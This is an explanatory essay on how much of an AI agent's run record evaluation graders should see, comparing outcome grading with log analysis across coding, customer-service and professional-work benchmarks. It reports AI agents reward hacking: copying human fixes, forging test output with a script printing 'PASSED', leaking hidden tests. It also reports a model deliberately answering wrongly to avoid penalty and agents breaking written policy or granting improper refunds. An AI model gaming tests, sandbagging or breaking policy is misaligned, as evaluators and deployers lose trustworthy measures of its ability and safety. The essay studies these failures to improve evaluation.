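# Should grading in AI evaluations depend on how the model was elicited?

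## What a grader of an AI system can be shown

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a task, the system attempts it, and a grader scores the attempt. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these scores shape decisions about which systems to release, fund and deploy.

An evaluation consists of elicitation followed by grading. Elicitation covers everything an evaluator does to get a performance out of the model: the wording of the prompt, worked examples, tools, the surrounding software, the amount of reasoning allowed, and the number of attempts. Evaluators disagree about how much of this the grader should see.

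### One run, from task to score

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of real bug reports from open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the bug was fixed. It must write a patch, which is a list of changes to the code. The model is not shown the tests or the patch that human developers wrote.

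In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of a harder successor to SWE-bench, each task has an instruction, a container image (a sealed copy of the project with the software needed to run it), a reference patch, a set of hidden tests, lists naming the tests that count, and a verifier that runs the tests and reads the results. The model should get only the instruction and the container image.

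A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that manages its memory, gives it tools and turns its text into actions. *SIA* (2026) divides the scaffold into a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every task), code that routes the model's tool requests, and code that extracts a final answer from the model's text. If the extraction code picks out the wrong line, the grader receives a wrong answer even though the model wrote the right one.

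The model then works in a loop. It writes some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and a request for an action such as opening a file or running a command. The environment returns the file's contents or an error message, the scaffold passes that to the model, and the model writes again. Kirgis and colleagues describe loops that run from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. The loop stops when the model submits its work or runs out of time, steps or money.

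The final output is what remains when the run ends, and the agent's closing message can differ from what it did. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The evaluation harness is the infrastructure that starts the run, logs what happens and calls the grader. In principle, its log records everything from the system prompt to the last file edit. In practice, the instructions come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to piece together exactly what the agent saw.

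### Test programs, people and AI judges

A grader can be a program, a person or an AI judge, which is a language model used as a grader. According to Anthropic, programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can fail a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. People set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive. AI judges can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run, and someone has to check them against human verdicts.

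Test programs usually receive the least information of any grader. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, users submit a file with three fields per task: the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch. The harness applies the patch and runs the tests. The file has no field for the prompt, the scaffold or the reasoning. *PLE* (2026), an engineering exam for agents, grades outside the agent's container, using a separate verifier that receives only the output files the task declares. A program can be given somewhat more. The grader in *Harness-Bench* (2026) checks the files an agent produced and the final state of the workspace, awards partial credit by module, and cuts the whole score to zero if a safety check fails. The step-by-step traces go to a separate analysis.

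A person could read the entire record, but few would want to when it runs to a million tokens. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of open-source projects to review patches, most of them by AI agents. METR deleted stray debugging files by hand, so that reviewers would not mark agents down for clutter the agents had not been told to remove, and otherwise left the patches unchanged. This small change to what graders saw was sensible, but it could have changed some verdicts.

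What an AI judge is shown can be set in a line of code. *Model Grading*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the standard judge in Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework. By default, this judge receives the task's original question, the model's final answer and a grading criterion. Setting `include_history` to true adds the full conversation. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* explains that, by default, the judge gets the question as it appears in the dataset, even if the scaffold changed it before the model read it.

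Other evaluators have given their judges very different amounts of access. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a judge that reads the question, the answer and every tool call with one that reads only the question and the answer. The two judges also have different jobs, since the first decides whether the record supports each factual claim and the second decides whether the answer is correct. The judge in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can also inspect the agent's workspace after the agent stops, using its own command line, screen and browser. For example, if the task was to export a PDF, the judge opens the PDF and compares it with the source.

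### A notation for what the grader sees

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) write a benchmark score as S(m, c, j), the score that model m gets under scaffold c from grader j. A leaderboard fixes one scaffold and one grader, then presents the result as a fact about m. The paper calls a grader criterion-valid if S rises strictly with the true quality of the submitted work.

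The notation doesn't include what the grader was shown, so we can add a fourth term, v, and write S(m, c, j, v). Here v selects the parts of a run's record that the grader sees, so if the record is r, the grader's input is v(r). The whole dispute is then about how to choose v.

By definition, if two runs r₁ and r₂ differ but v(r₁) = v(r₂), no grader working from v can tell them apart. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how easily evaluators can miss the consequences of this. Mohammadi generated 100 correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk and planted single faults in copies of them, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A mid-sized AI judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those faulty runs, depending on the fault type, which looks like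 partial success, but it flagged the clean originals just as often. Mohammadi's measure, the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the clean runs they came from, was therefore zero.

The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. When Mohammadi showed it every step but asked only about the reply, the difference between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs dropped from 1.00 to 0.69. So v sets a ceiling on the judge's performance, and the judge's instructions affect how close it gets. Even the step-checking judge can still fall far short. In another fault type, it could see that the agent's reply contained an invented promise. Mohammadi used four such sentences, and the judge caught one of them every time but the other three only once in 42 cases.

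### Three runs that end in the same patch

Suppose a test fails because a date library crashes on 29 February, and a coding agent must make the test pass. Three runs end in the same one-line patch.

- In the reasoned run, the agent reproduces the crash, reads the parser, notices that a validity check uses the wrong year, and corrects it.
- In the copied run, the agent searches the repository's later history, which someone forgot to remove, finds the commit that fixed the bug and applies it.
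- In the led run, the scaffold's system prompt contains a tip that date bugs in this library usually come from the year passed to the validity check. The agent goes straight there.

Each row of the table adds something to the view above it.

| What the grader receives (v) | Can it pick out the copied run? | Can it pick out the led run? |
|---|---|---|
| The patch | No | No |
| + the task text | No | No |
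| + actions and environment responses | Yes, if the log caught the lookup | No |
| + chain of thought | Yes, if the log or the reasoning shows the lookup | Only if the model mentions the tip |
| + system prompt and scaffold settings | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |

Better tests would not help distinguish the first two rows, because the patches are identical. A grader can recognize the copied run from the agent's actions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the traces that such shortcuts leave, including searches through the repository's version history and downloads of ready-made patch files. The led run is harder to recognize, because an agent that opens the right file at once looks like an unusually good debugger to a grader who isn't shown the system prompt. Even a grader who sees the tip in the system prompt still has to guess whether the agent needed it.

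Copied runs are common. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. An AI auditor read the task and the full record of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, without being told which had passed. The audit found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix rather than derived it. Yet when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from the web on 351 solved tasks, and that it still solved 237 of them once they blocked the source. So a grader who can see from the record that a model copied still can't conclude that it was unable to do the work itself.

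Dan and colleagues also found cases similar to the led run, but with the tip in the task text instead of the scaffold. One instruction specified which error-handling block to edit and which function call it surrounded. They rewrote the instruction to describe only the required behaviour.

Even the full record can't always show how an agent reached its answer. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about videos, acknowledges that a genuine record cannot reliably be distinguished from one written afterwards by someone who already knew the answer and included all the right evidence. A similar problem could arise without anyone faking a record. A fourth agent might remember the date-library fix from its training data and write out a plausible diagnosis before applying it. Its record could match the reasoned run line by line, and cutting off internet access would not prevent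 this because the agent would be relying on memory.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

Dan and colleagues define a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A grader can make a task invalid by failing a solution that satisfies the instruction or by passing one that doesn't.

A false positive is a failed attempt that the grader marks as a success. In one of their tasks, the hidden tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a lookup function that always returned "false" passed. They discarded that task, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged ones. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that wrong patches still passed on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite queries but was only a table of the 16 queries in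 the tests.

A false negative is a good attempt that the grader marks as a failure. In another of Dan and colleagues' tasks, agents followed the instruction and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and the tasks and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues estimate that overly strict numerical ranges caused a 17% underestimate, so the other changes account for most of the increase.

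Showing the grader more can increase such errors when the grader is a test program. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests inside the container where the agent had just been working, so the grade depended on everything the agent had left there. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without touching the code. They narrowed the input by saving the patch, applying it to a fresh copy and running the tests there. This stops forgeries outside the patch but not a fake library inside it, so they also audit the patches and scan the records. One evaluation can therefore use a grader with a narrow v alongside an auditor with a wide one.

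The evaluator has to decide what the score should describe before anyone can say whether the copied run is a false positive. The run's patch is correct, so the pass is right if the score describes the patch, but wrong if it describes debugging skill.

### Two senses of "depend on elicitation"

A grade can depend on elicitation because v includes the system prompt or the scaffold's settings and the grader takes them into account. It can also depend on elicitation when v contains nothing about c, because changing c changes S.

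The second kind of dependence is widespread. τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, grades by outcome and gives its scorer no information about the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues still found that switching among its four native scaffolds shifted the same model's reward by up to 0.267, out of a maximum of 1, and changed which models ranked highest.

Part of any such shift may be real, since an agent with better tools does better work, but some of it may be accidental. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that Inspect's answer-extracting graders mark a response incorrect when the required format is missing, so right answers can be marked wrong if the prompt doesn't mention the format. Dan and colleagues found that two scaffolds gave agents a different version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component with its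 own version, the grader crashed on that component, and the trial counted as a failure.

Blinding, or hiding from the grader which model, prompt or scaffold produced the work, removes the first kind of dependence but does not change the second. Showing the grader the record does not measure the second kind. Zhang and colleagues could measure it only because they ran the same model under each scaffold and compared the scores.

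## The view that graders should see only the final output

Outcome grading means scoring only the final answer or the final state of the environment. The case for it starts from what users get. A customer who asks an airline's agent to move a flight either gets a new booking or doesn't, and a firm that asks for a spreadsheet gets only the spreadsheet. A careful search that ends at the wrong answer helps neither of them. If a score is supposed to predict the results users will get, the grader should look at those results.

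Supporters also point out that most tasks have many good solutions. Anthropic warns evaluators against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. It advises them to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". In a conversation with a customer, there may be no standard path, since the agent's next step depends on what the customer writes. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on agent benchmarks, concludes that correctness must therefore be judged by the resulting state of the world.

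Supporters of this view also argue that grading only the output is fairer. A grader who doesn't know which model or method produced the work can't favour one. The grader can also use one standard for every scaffold, whereas grading the steps would require separate standards for an agent that fixes a bug with three commands and one that uses a dozen sub-agents.

Few evaluators apply this view without exceptions. Anthropic treats it as a default, but also recommends grading the tone of a conversation and reading transcripts to check the graders. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, but suggests using an AI judge to assess the steps the agent chose. Systems that generate tasks automatically can be stricter. *Terminal-World* (2026), which generates tasks for command-line agents, instructs the model writing each test program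 that the program must not inspect the agent's messages or tool traces. *FACET* (2026), a similar system, tests the final files and their behaviour so that alternative solutions can pass.

### Checking a database or running the tests

τ-bench is a clear example of end-state grading. In one of the tasks that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) describe in *τ-bench*, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The score is

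r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, in which the bottle's return is the only change. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may look up whatever records it likes and phrase the conversation in any way.

Grading by end state works only if each task has exactly one correct end state. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and inspected every task with a low success rate for ambiguity. They acknowledge that the tasks take slow, careful work, which then allows fast grading without subjective judgments.

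When a second good end state does exist, outcome grading punishes originality just as a checklist of steps would. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It reached a better result for the customer than the task's author had planned, and failed. (The airline might have sided with the grader.)

Coding benchmarks run unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. The original *SWE-bench* (2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which presents a cleaned-up subset, explains that each patch must pass two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set already passes and should keep passing, which shows that the patch broke nothing else.

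Unit tests can still accidentally require a particular method. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem that asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A working patch that gives the function another name crashes the tests on import. So hiding the model's method from the grader doesn't guarantee that the grade is independent of it, because the test's author also has to avoid requiring a particular method.

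### Blinded experts in GDPval

Unit tests can't measure whether a slide deck would satisfy a client, so *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, used human experts as graders. A grader from the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, some by models and some by people, and ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team collected three outputs from every model for each task, and three graders assessed each output.

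The team ran Claude through its own user interface, to get its file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models web search, a code interpreter and some extra software libraries. The graders needed no separate rules for these different set-ups, because they judged only the finished work.

The same design can measure the effect of elicitation without telling the grader how the model was elicited. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its deliverables rigorously, including by rendering them as images. The share of agents that inspected their work this way rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of the PDFs, disappeared, and the win rate against human experts rose by 5 percentage points. An expert who doesn't know which prompt produced a file can't reward the prompt for sounding thorough. Supporters who focus on methodology consider this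 the best reason for blinding, because it lets an evaluator test a change in elicitation much as researchers test a drug in a blinded trial.

GDPval acknowledges that its blinding was imperfect. It removed model names from the filenames but left clues in the style and content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a grader's preference could easily have changed a verdict.

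*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) applies the design to an AI judge, masking the two candidates' identities and balancing the order in which they appear. Three judge models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of verdicts. This agreement measures consistency, but the judges could still share a bias.

### What blinding does in medicine

Medical researchers have spent decades studying and measuring how knowing a patient's treatment can bias the person assessing the outcome. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, in nearly all cases on the same patients. They could analyse 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients.

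Their measure is a "ratio of odds ratios". The odds of failure are the number of patients who failed to improve divided by the number who improved. A trial's odds ratio is the odds of failure under the new treatment divided by the odds under the control treatment, so a value below 1 favours the new treatment. The ratio of odds ratios is the unblinded assessors' odds ratio divided by the blinded assessors' odds ratio. If it is below 1, the unblinded assessors were more optimistic about the treatment.

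In an invented trial with 100 patients in each group, a blinded assessor counts 40 failures among the treated patients and 50 among the controls, for an odds ratio of (40/60) ÷ (50/50) = 0.67. An unblinded assessor agrees about the controls but sees improvement in ten of the treated failures, for an odds ratio of (30/70) ÷ (50/50) = 0.43. The second odds ratio divided by the first is 0.64.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared odds ratios based on unblinded and blinded assessments of the same trials. The average ratio of unblinded to blinded was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which means that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. The ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across individual trials, and they advise against using the average as a correction factor.

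Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and changing the verdicts on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias towards the treatment. Unblinded assessors were more lenient towards both groups, recording 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the treatment groups and 18% fewer in the control groups. An AI benchmark could likewise report high agreement between graders who know the model's name and graders who don't, and still rank the models wrongly, because a few verdicts biased in the same direction are enough to change the ranking.

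A much larger study later found almost no average difference between trials with and without blinded assessors. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND and co-authored by Hróbjartsson, drew on 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. For subjective outcomes reported by an observer, it compared the two groups across 46 meta-analyses and found an average ratio of 1.01, with a 95% credible interval from 0.86 to 1.18. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found much the same for the side effects of drugs, with a ratio of 1.00 across 858 trials.

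Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial, whereas MetaBLIND compared different trials of similar treatments. Trials that blind their assessors differ in other ways too. In MetaBLIND, they were more likely to conceal from recruiters which group the next patient would join. Moustgaard and colleagues would expect such differences in quality to inflate the apparent effect of blinding, which makes the null result harder to dismiss. But they also say confounding could hide a real effect, because trials run under looser, everyday conditions may both skip blinding and find smaller benefits.

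The within-trial evidence also has a weakness, since few trials use two sets of assessors and those that do may be unusual. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review that pooled studies of both kinds, still found moderate-certainty evidence of exaggeration within trials and only low-certainty evidence from comparisons between trials. Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by their result, called for a replication, and recommended that trials keep blinding where they can.

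AI grading is closer to the 2012 design. An evaluator can give the same spreadsheet to two graders, tell only one which model made it, and repeat this thousands of times at little cost. Comparing benchmarks that blind their graders with benchmarks that don't would reproduce MetaBLIND's difficulties, because such benchmarks also differ in tasks, models and rubrics.

The 36% figure can't be applied directly to AI grading. It comes from clinicians who hoped a treatment would work, and how much labels sway AI judges would have to be measured separately. It also comes mostly from subjective outcomes, such as whether a wound has healed. The 2012 review included no trials with clearly objective outcomes such as death, where it suggests there would be less bias. Blinding therefore matters a good deal for GDPval but hardly at all for τ-bench, where a program grades the more objective question of whether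 two databases match.

The medical evidence also doesn't fully support the view that graders should see only the final output. Blinding in medicine hides which treatment a patient received. An evaluator could do the equivalent by removing the names of the model and scaffold from a log and showing the grader everything else. Supporters of outcome grading can answer that this would rarely work, because if a finished document can reveal its author through its punctuation, a log of several hundred steps will probably reveal more. The medical evidence is therefore a reason to be cautious about showing logs to graders, but a weaker reason than it first appears for hiding them altogether.

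### When the output is right for the wrong reason

Yao and colleagues admit that an agent in τ-bench could break the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. People who hold this view usually reply that the task and the test should be fixed, and that the grader should still see only the final output.

Luck is the easiest problem to detect from final outputs alone, because lucky successes seldom repeat. τ-bench reports a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of passing the same task eight times in a row was about 25%. Repeated attempts can reveal this inconsistency without anyone reading a transcript, but they can't expose a shortcut that works every time.

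Evaluators can change the environment so that the shortcut is unavailable. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs the benchmark without network access and deletes the project's later history so that models can't look up the human fix. τ-bench's tools refuse a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Its designers could also have a tool reject any return the customer hasn't approved.

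Evaluators can also write better tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a bug in a plotting library that mishandled missing values in either of two inputs. The test covered only the case where both had missing values, so a partial fix could pass. Adding a test with missing values in only one input would catch that fix. Citing *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier study, the paper also reports that agents could pass 5.3% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the reported problem. FACET checks its tests while producing tasks, accepting a task only if the test program rejects the untouched starting state and passes a reference solution in a clean environment.

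A more inventive fix is to design tasks whose outcome reveals cheating. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) asks agents to set up software projects that can't be set up legitimately. An honest agent reports that the job is impossible. If the project's tests pass, the agent must have faked something, so the grader can label the run as cheating from the final state alone. The researchers examined a subset of runs to check that these labels were reliable.

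Results from Datacurve, the company behind the coding benchmark DeepSWE, are encouraging about how well repair works in general. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve used an AI judge to check the test programs' verdicts on 30 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. Datacurve has an obvious interest in this result, but a gap that large suggests that careful test-writing can reduce both kinds of error.

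OpenAI's experience is less encouraging. To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500. In 2026 it audited 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4%. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously faulty. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for things the description didn't specify. For one problem, the tests covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

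OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but within months it found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 of the benchmark's problems, found that the most common fault was lenient tests, some of which barely checked the required function. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes blocking access to GitHub, which hosts the original fixes, but warns that more powerful models may still find other ways to game the test.

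Repair also depends on someone reading the records. OpenAI first saw signs that its models had trained on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible problems. In one chain of thought, the model recalled from the software's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. Supporters of outcome grading can accept having an auditor read the records while the grader sees only the output, but scores awarded before a repair remain wrong until someone reruns the benchmark or withdraws them.

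Some requirements concern how the model reaches the output, and these are the hardest to cover by improving a check of the output alone. A Matter of TASTE notes that a check of the final state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction, among other things, but uses one anyway for simplicity and comparability with earlier results. Anthropic's sample design for a refund task checks both the database and the log, where it looks for the call that verified the customer's identity.

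## The view that graders should see the whole record

The opposite view is based on what a pass or fail leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues, from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Transluce and elsewhere, argue that people who rely on a benchmark score usually infer that the agent has the skill being tested, that the skill will carry over to real use, and that the agent will use it safely. Kirgis and colleagues think evaluators can check these inferences only through log analysis, the systematic study of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs.

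They don't ask every grader to score the agent's steps. In their case study, a program assigned the grades, and they read the logs to find out which grades to trust. METR goes further and changes a run's grade when its reviewers find cheating in the record.

Either way, the reader of the record needs to know how the evaluator elicited the model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reader must see all the instructions and constraints an agent was working under to decide whether it cheated. For example, a web search may be forbidden in one task but expected in another.

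### Scores that are too high or too low

Shortcuts inflate scores. One agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the project's scripts, but it worked from text files in the project instead. Other agents have looked up a benchmark's answers online. An evaluator who sees only the results would credit these agents with skills they never used.

Kirgis and colleagues list at least as many ways for a score to be too low. Researchers at Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that were missing from the benchmark's default scaffold. UK AISI underestimated models on another cybersecurity evaluation because the models abruptly refused in some runs and quietly stopped engaging with the task in others. The grader scored both as failures, and without the logs the researchers might have concluded that the models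 couldn't carry out the attacks.

Scoring rules also lower scores. The strict numerical ranges on CORE-Bench did this, and a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another evaluation, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much as possible. A model can also fail on purpose. OpenAI's o3 once reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because it would be penalized for doing too well.

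These failures look the same on a leaderboard but need different fixes. For example, installing a package won't help if the model refused the task, and a better prompt won't fix a bug in the grader.

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

The second inference, from skill to usefulness, can fail even when the score is accurate. The main evidence is a METR study in which four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, and they could accept it or request changes, as they would in their normal work.

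Maintainers' decisions are noisy, so METR also submitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automated tests' scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug.

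The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, so weak elicitation may explain part of the gap.

Kirgis and colleagues include this study in a table of threats identified through log analysis, but the maintainers were reviewing patches, not logs. The study shows that an expert who reads the output can catch problems that unit tests miss, which supporters of outcome grading would accept. Better support for log analysis comes from SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark on which agents rarely succeeded. Some agents wrote unit tests for their own solutions, which was associated with better intermediate results but not better final scores. An evaluator could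 see this sign of progress only in the logs.

### Successful runs that break the rules

The third inference is that a capable agent is safe to deploy. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Levy and colleagues in which web agents managed code repositories and handled online shopping under a written policy. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. Failures can differ just as much, yet a coding agent that makes a syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes an entire branch of the project.

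An evaluator can add a check to the outcome test for each rule that someone thought of in advance. But these checks can't distinguish an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly from one that never considered it, because their outputs are identical and only their reasoning differs.

### Fifty airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tested their method on the airline part of τ-bench, which has 50 tasks. They used runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all with the same simple scaffold. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and that the more capable agents failed relatively often. This pattern suggests that the answer key may be wrong, because a good agent that follows the airline's policy would then keep failing.

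They used these tasks to write a rubric for two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges received the full log, the policy and the answer key. A failed run counted as evidence of a faulty task only if it met three conditions:

- the agent had complied with the written policy;
- it had reasonably followed the customer's instructions;
- the best explanation for the failure was an ambiguous instruction, or an answer key that conflicted with the policy or the database.

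Kirgis and colleagues then checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine tasks, the expected actions conflicted with the policy, for example by including a cancellation it forbids. In eight, the instructions were ambiguous, and the simulated customer sometimes strayed from the intended task, in one case by confusing the direction of a flight. The other eight had faults in the database, the tools or the grading. For example, a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

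Kirgis and colleagues measured performance with pass^5, which is τ-bench's pass^k for five attempts. The average across models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. They describe this as under-elicitation by nearly half, but most of the faults were in the tasks and the grading, so better elicitation wouldn't have fixed them.

Almost all of the increase comes from removing tasks that agents could hardly ever pass five times in a row. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks equals 10.4 tasks passed reliably, and 40.0% over 25 tasks equals 10, so the faulty half of the benchmark contributed only 0.4 of a task. Removing tasks that nearly everyone fails always raises the average, so the strength of the result depends on the strength of the evidence that those tasks were faulty.

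That evidence is fairly strong. After finishing their analysis, Kirgis and colleagues found that a team at Amazon had already checked the same benchmark by hand. The Amazon team had flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 from Kirgis and colleagues' analysis.

However, the rubric required the judges to stop as soon as they saw that a run had passed, so the search could reveal undeserved failures but not undeserved successes. An agent that skipped a required confirmation but reached the right final state would still have counted as successful. True performance on the sound tasks could therefore be below 40.0%.

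The logs also helped distinguish models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Kirgis and colleagues used an AI judge to find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

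### How METR scores runs with cheating

METR uses the record to change the grades of individual runs. Its main measure of software ability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that METR predicts an agent will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it runs the agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in total. METR flags possible reward hacking with AI models, keyword searches and manual reading. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores.

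The standard rule is to mark a cheating attempt as a failure. METR (2026) applied this rule in June to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

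The estimate depends enormously on what METR does with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement, and it says estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Still, this case is probably the best single argument for reading the record, because an evaluator who looked only at final results would have arrived at over 270 hours and might not have noticed anything wrong.

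METR's experience also shows how little a reader can do about cheating after the fact. Discarding the cheating runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which Dan and colleagues' results suggest will often be wrong. METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks to find out what GPT-5.6 Sol could do honestly.

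The correction also depends on elicitation. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A different prompt might have led to fewer cheating attempts, and so to a different time horizon, even under the same grading rule.

### Three objections

Kirgis and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that evaluators wouldn't need logs if they built better benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory but doubt that even careful evaluators can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar point about agents that can write and run code, since this ability gives them many unintended ways to complete a task.

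Many faults also come from the way benchmarks are made. OpenAI explains that the tests in open-source projects are often too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change, not to accept every correct solution. But it adds that such flaws have become easier to detect. The reply shows that someone has to read logs to find the faults, but an auditor can do this instead of the grader.

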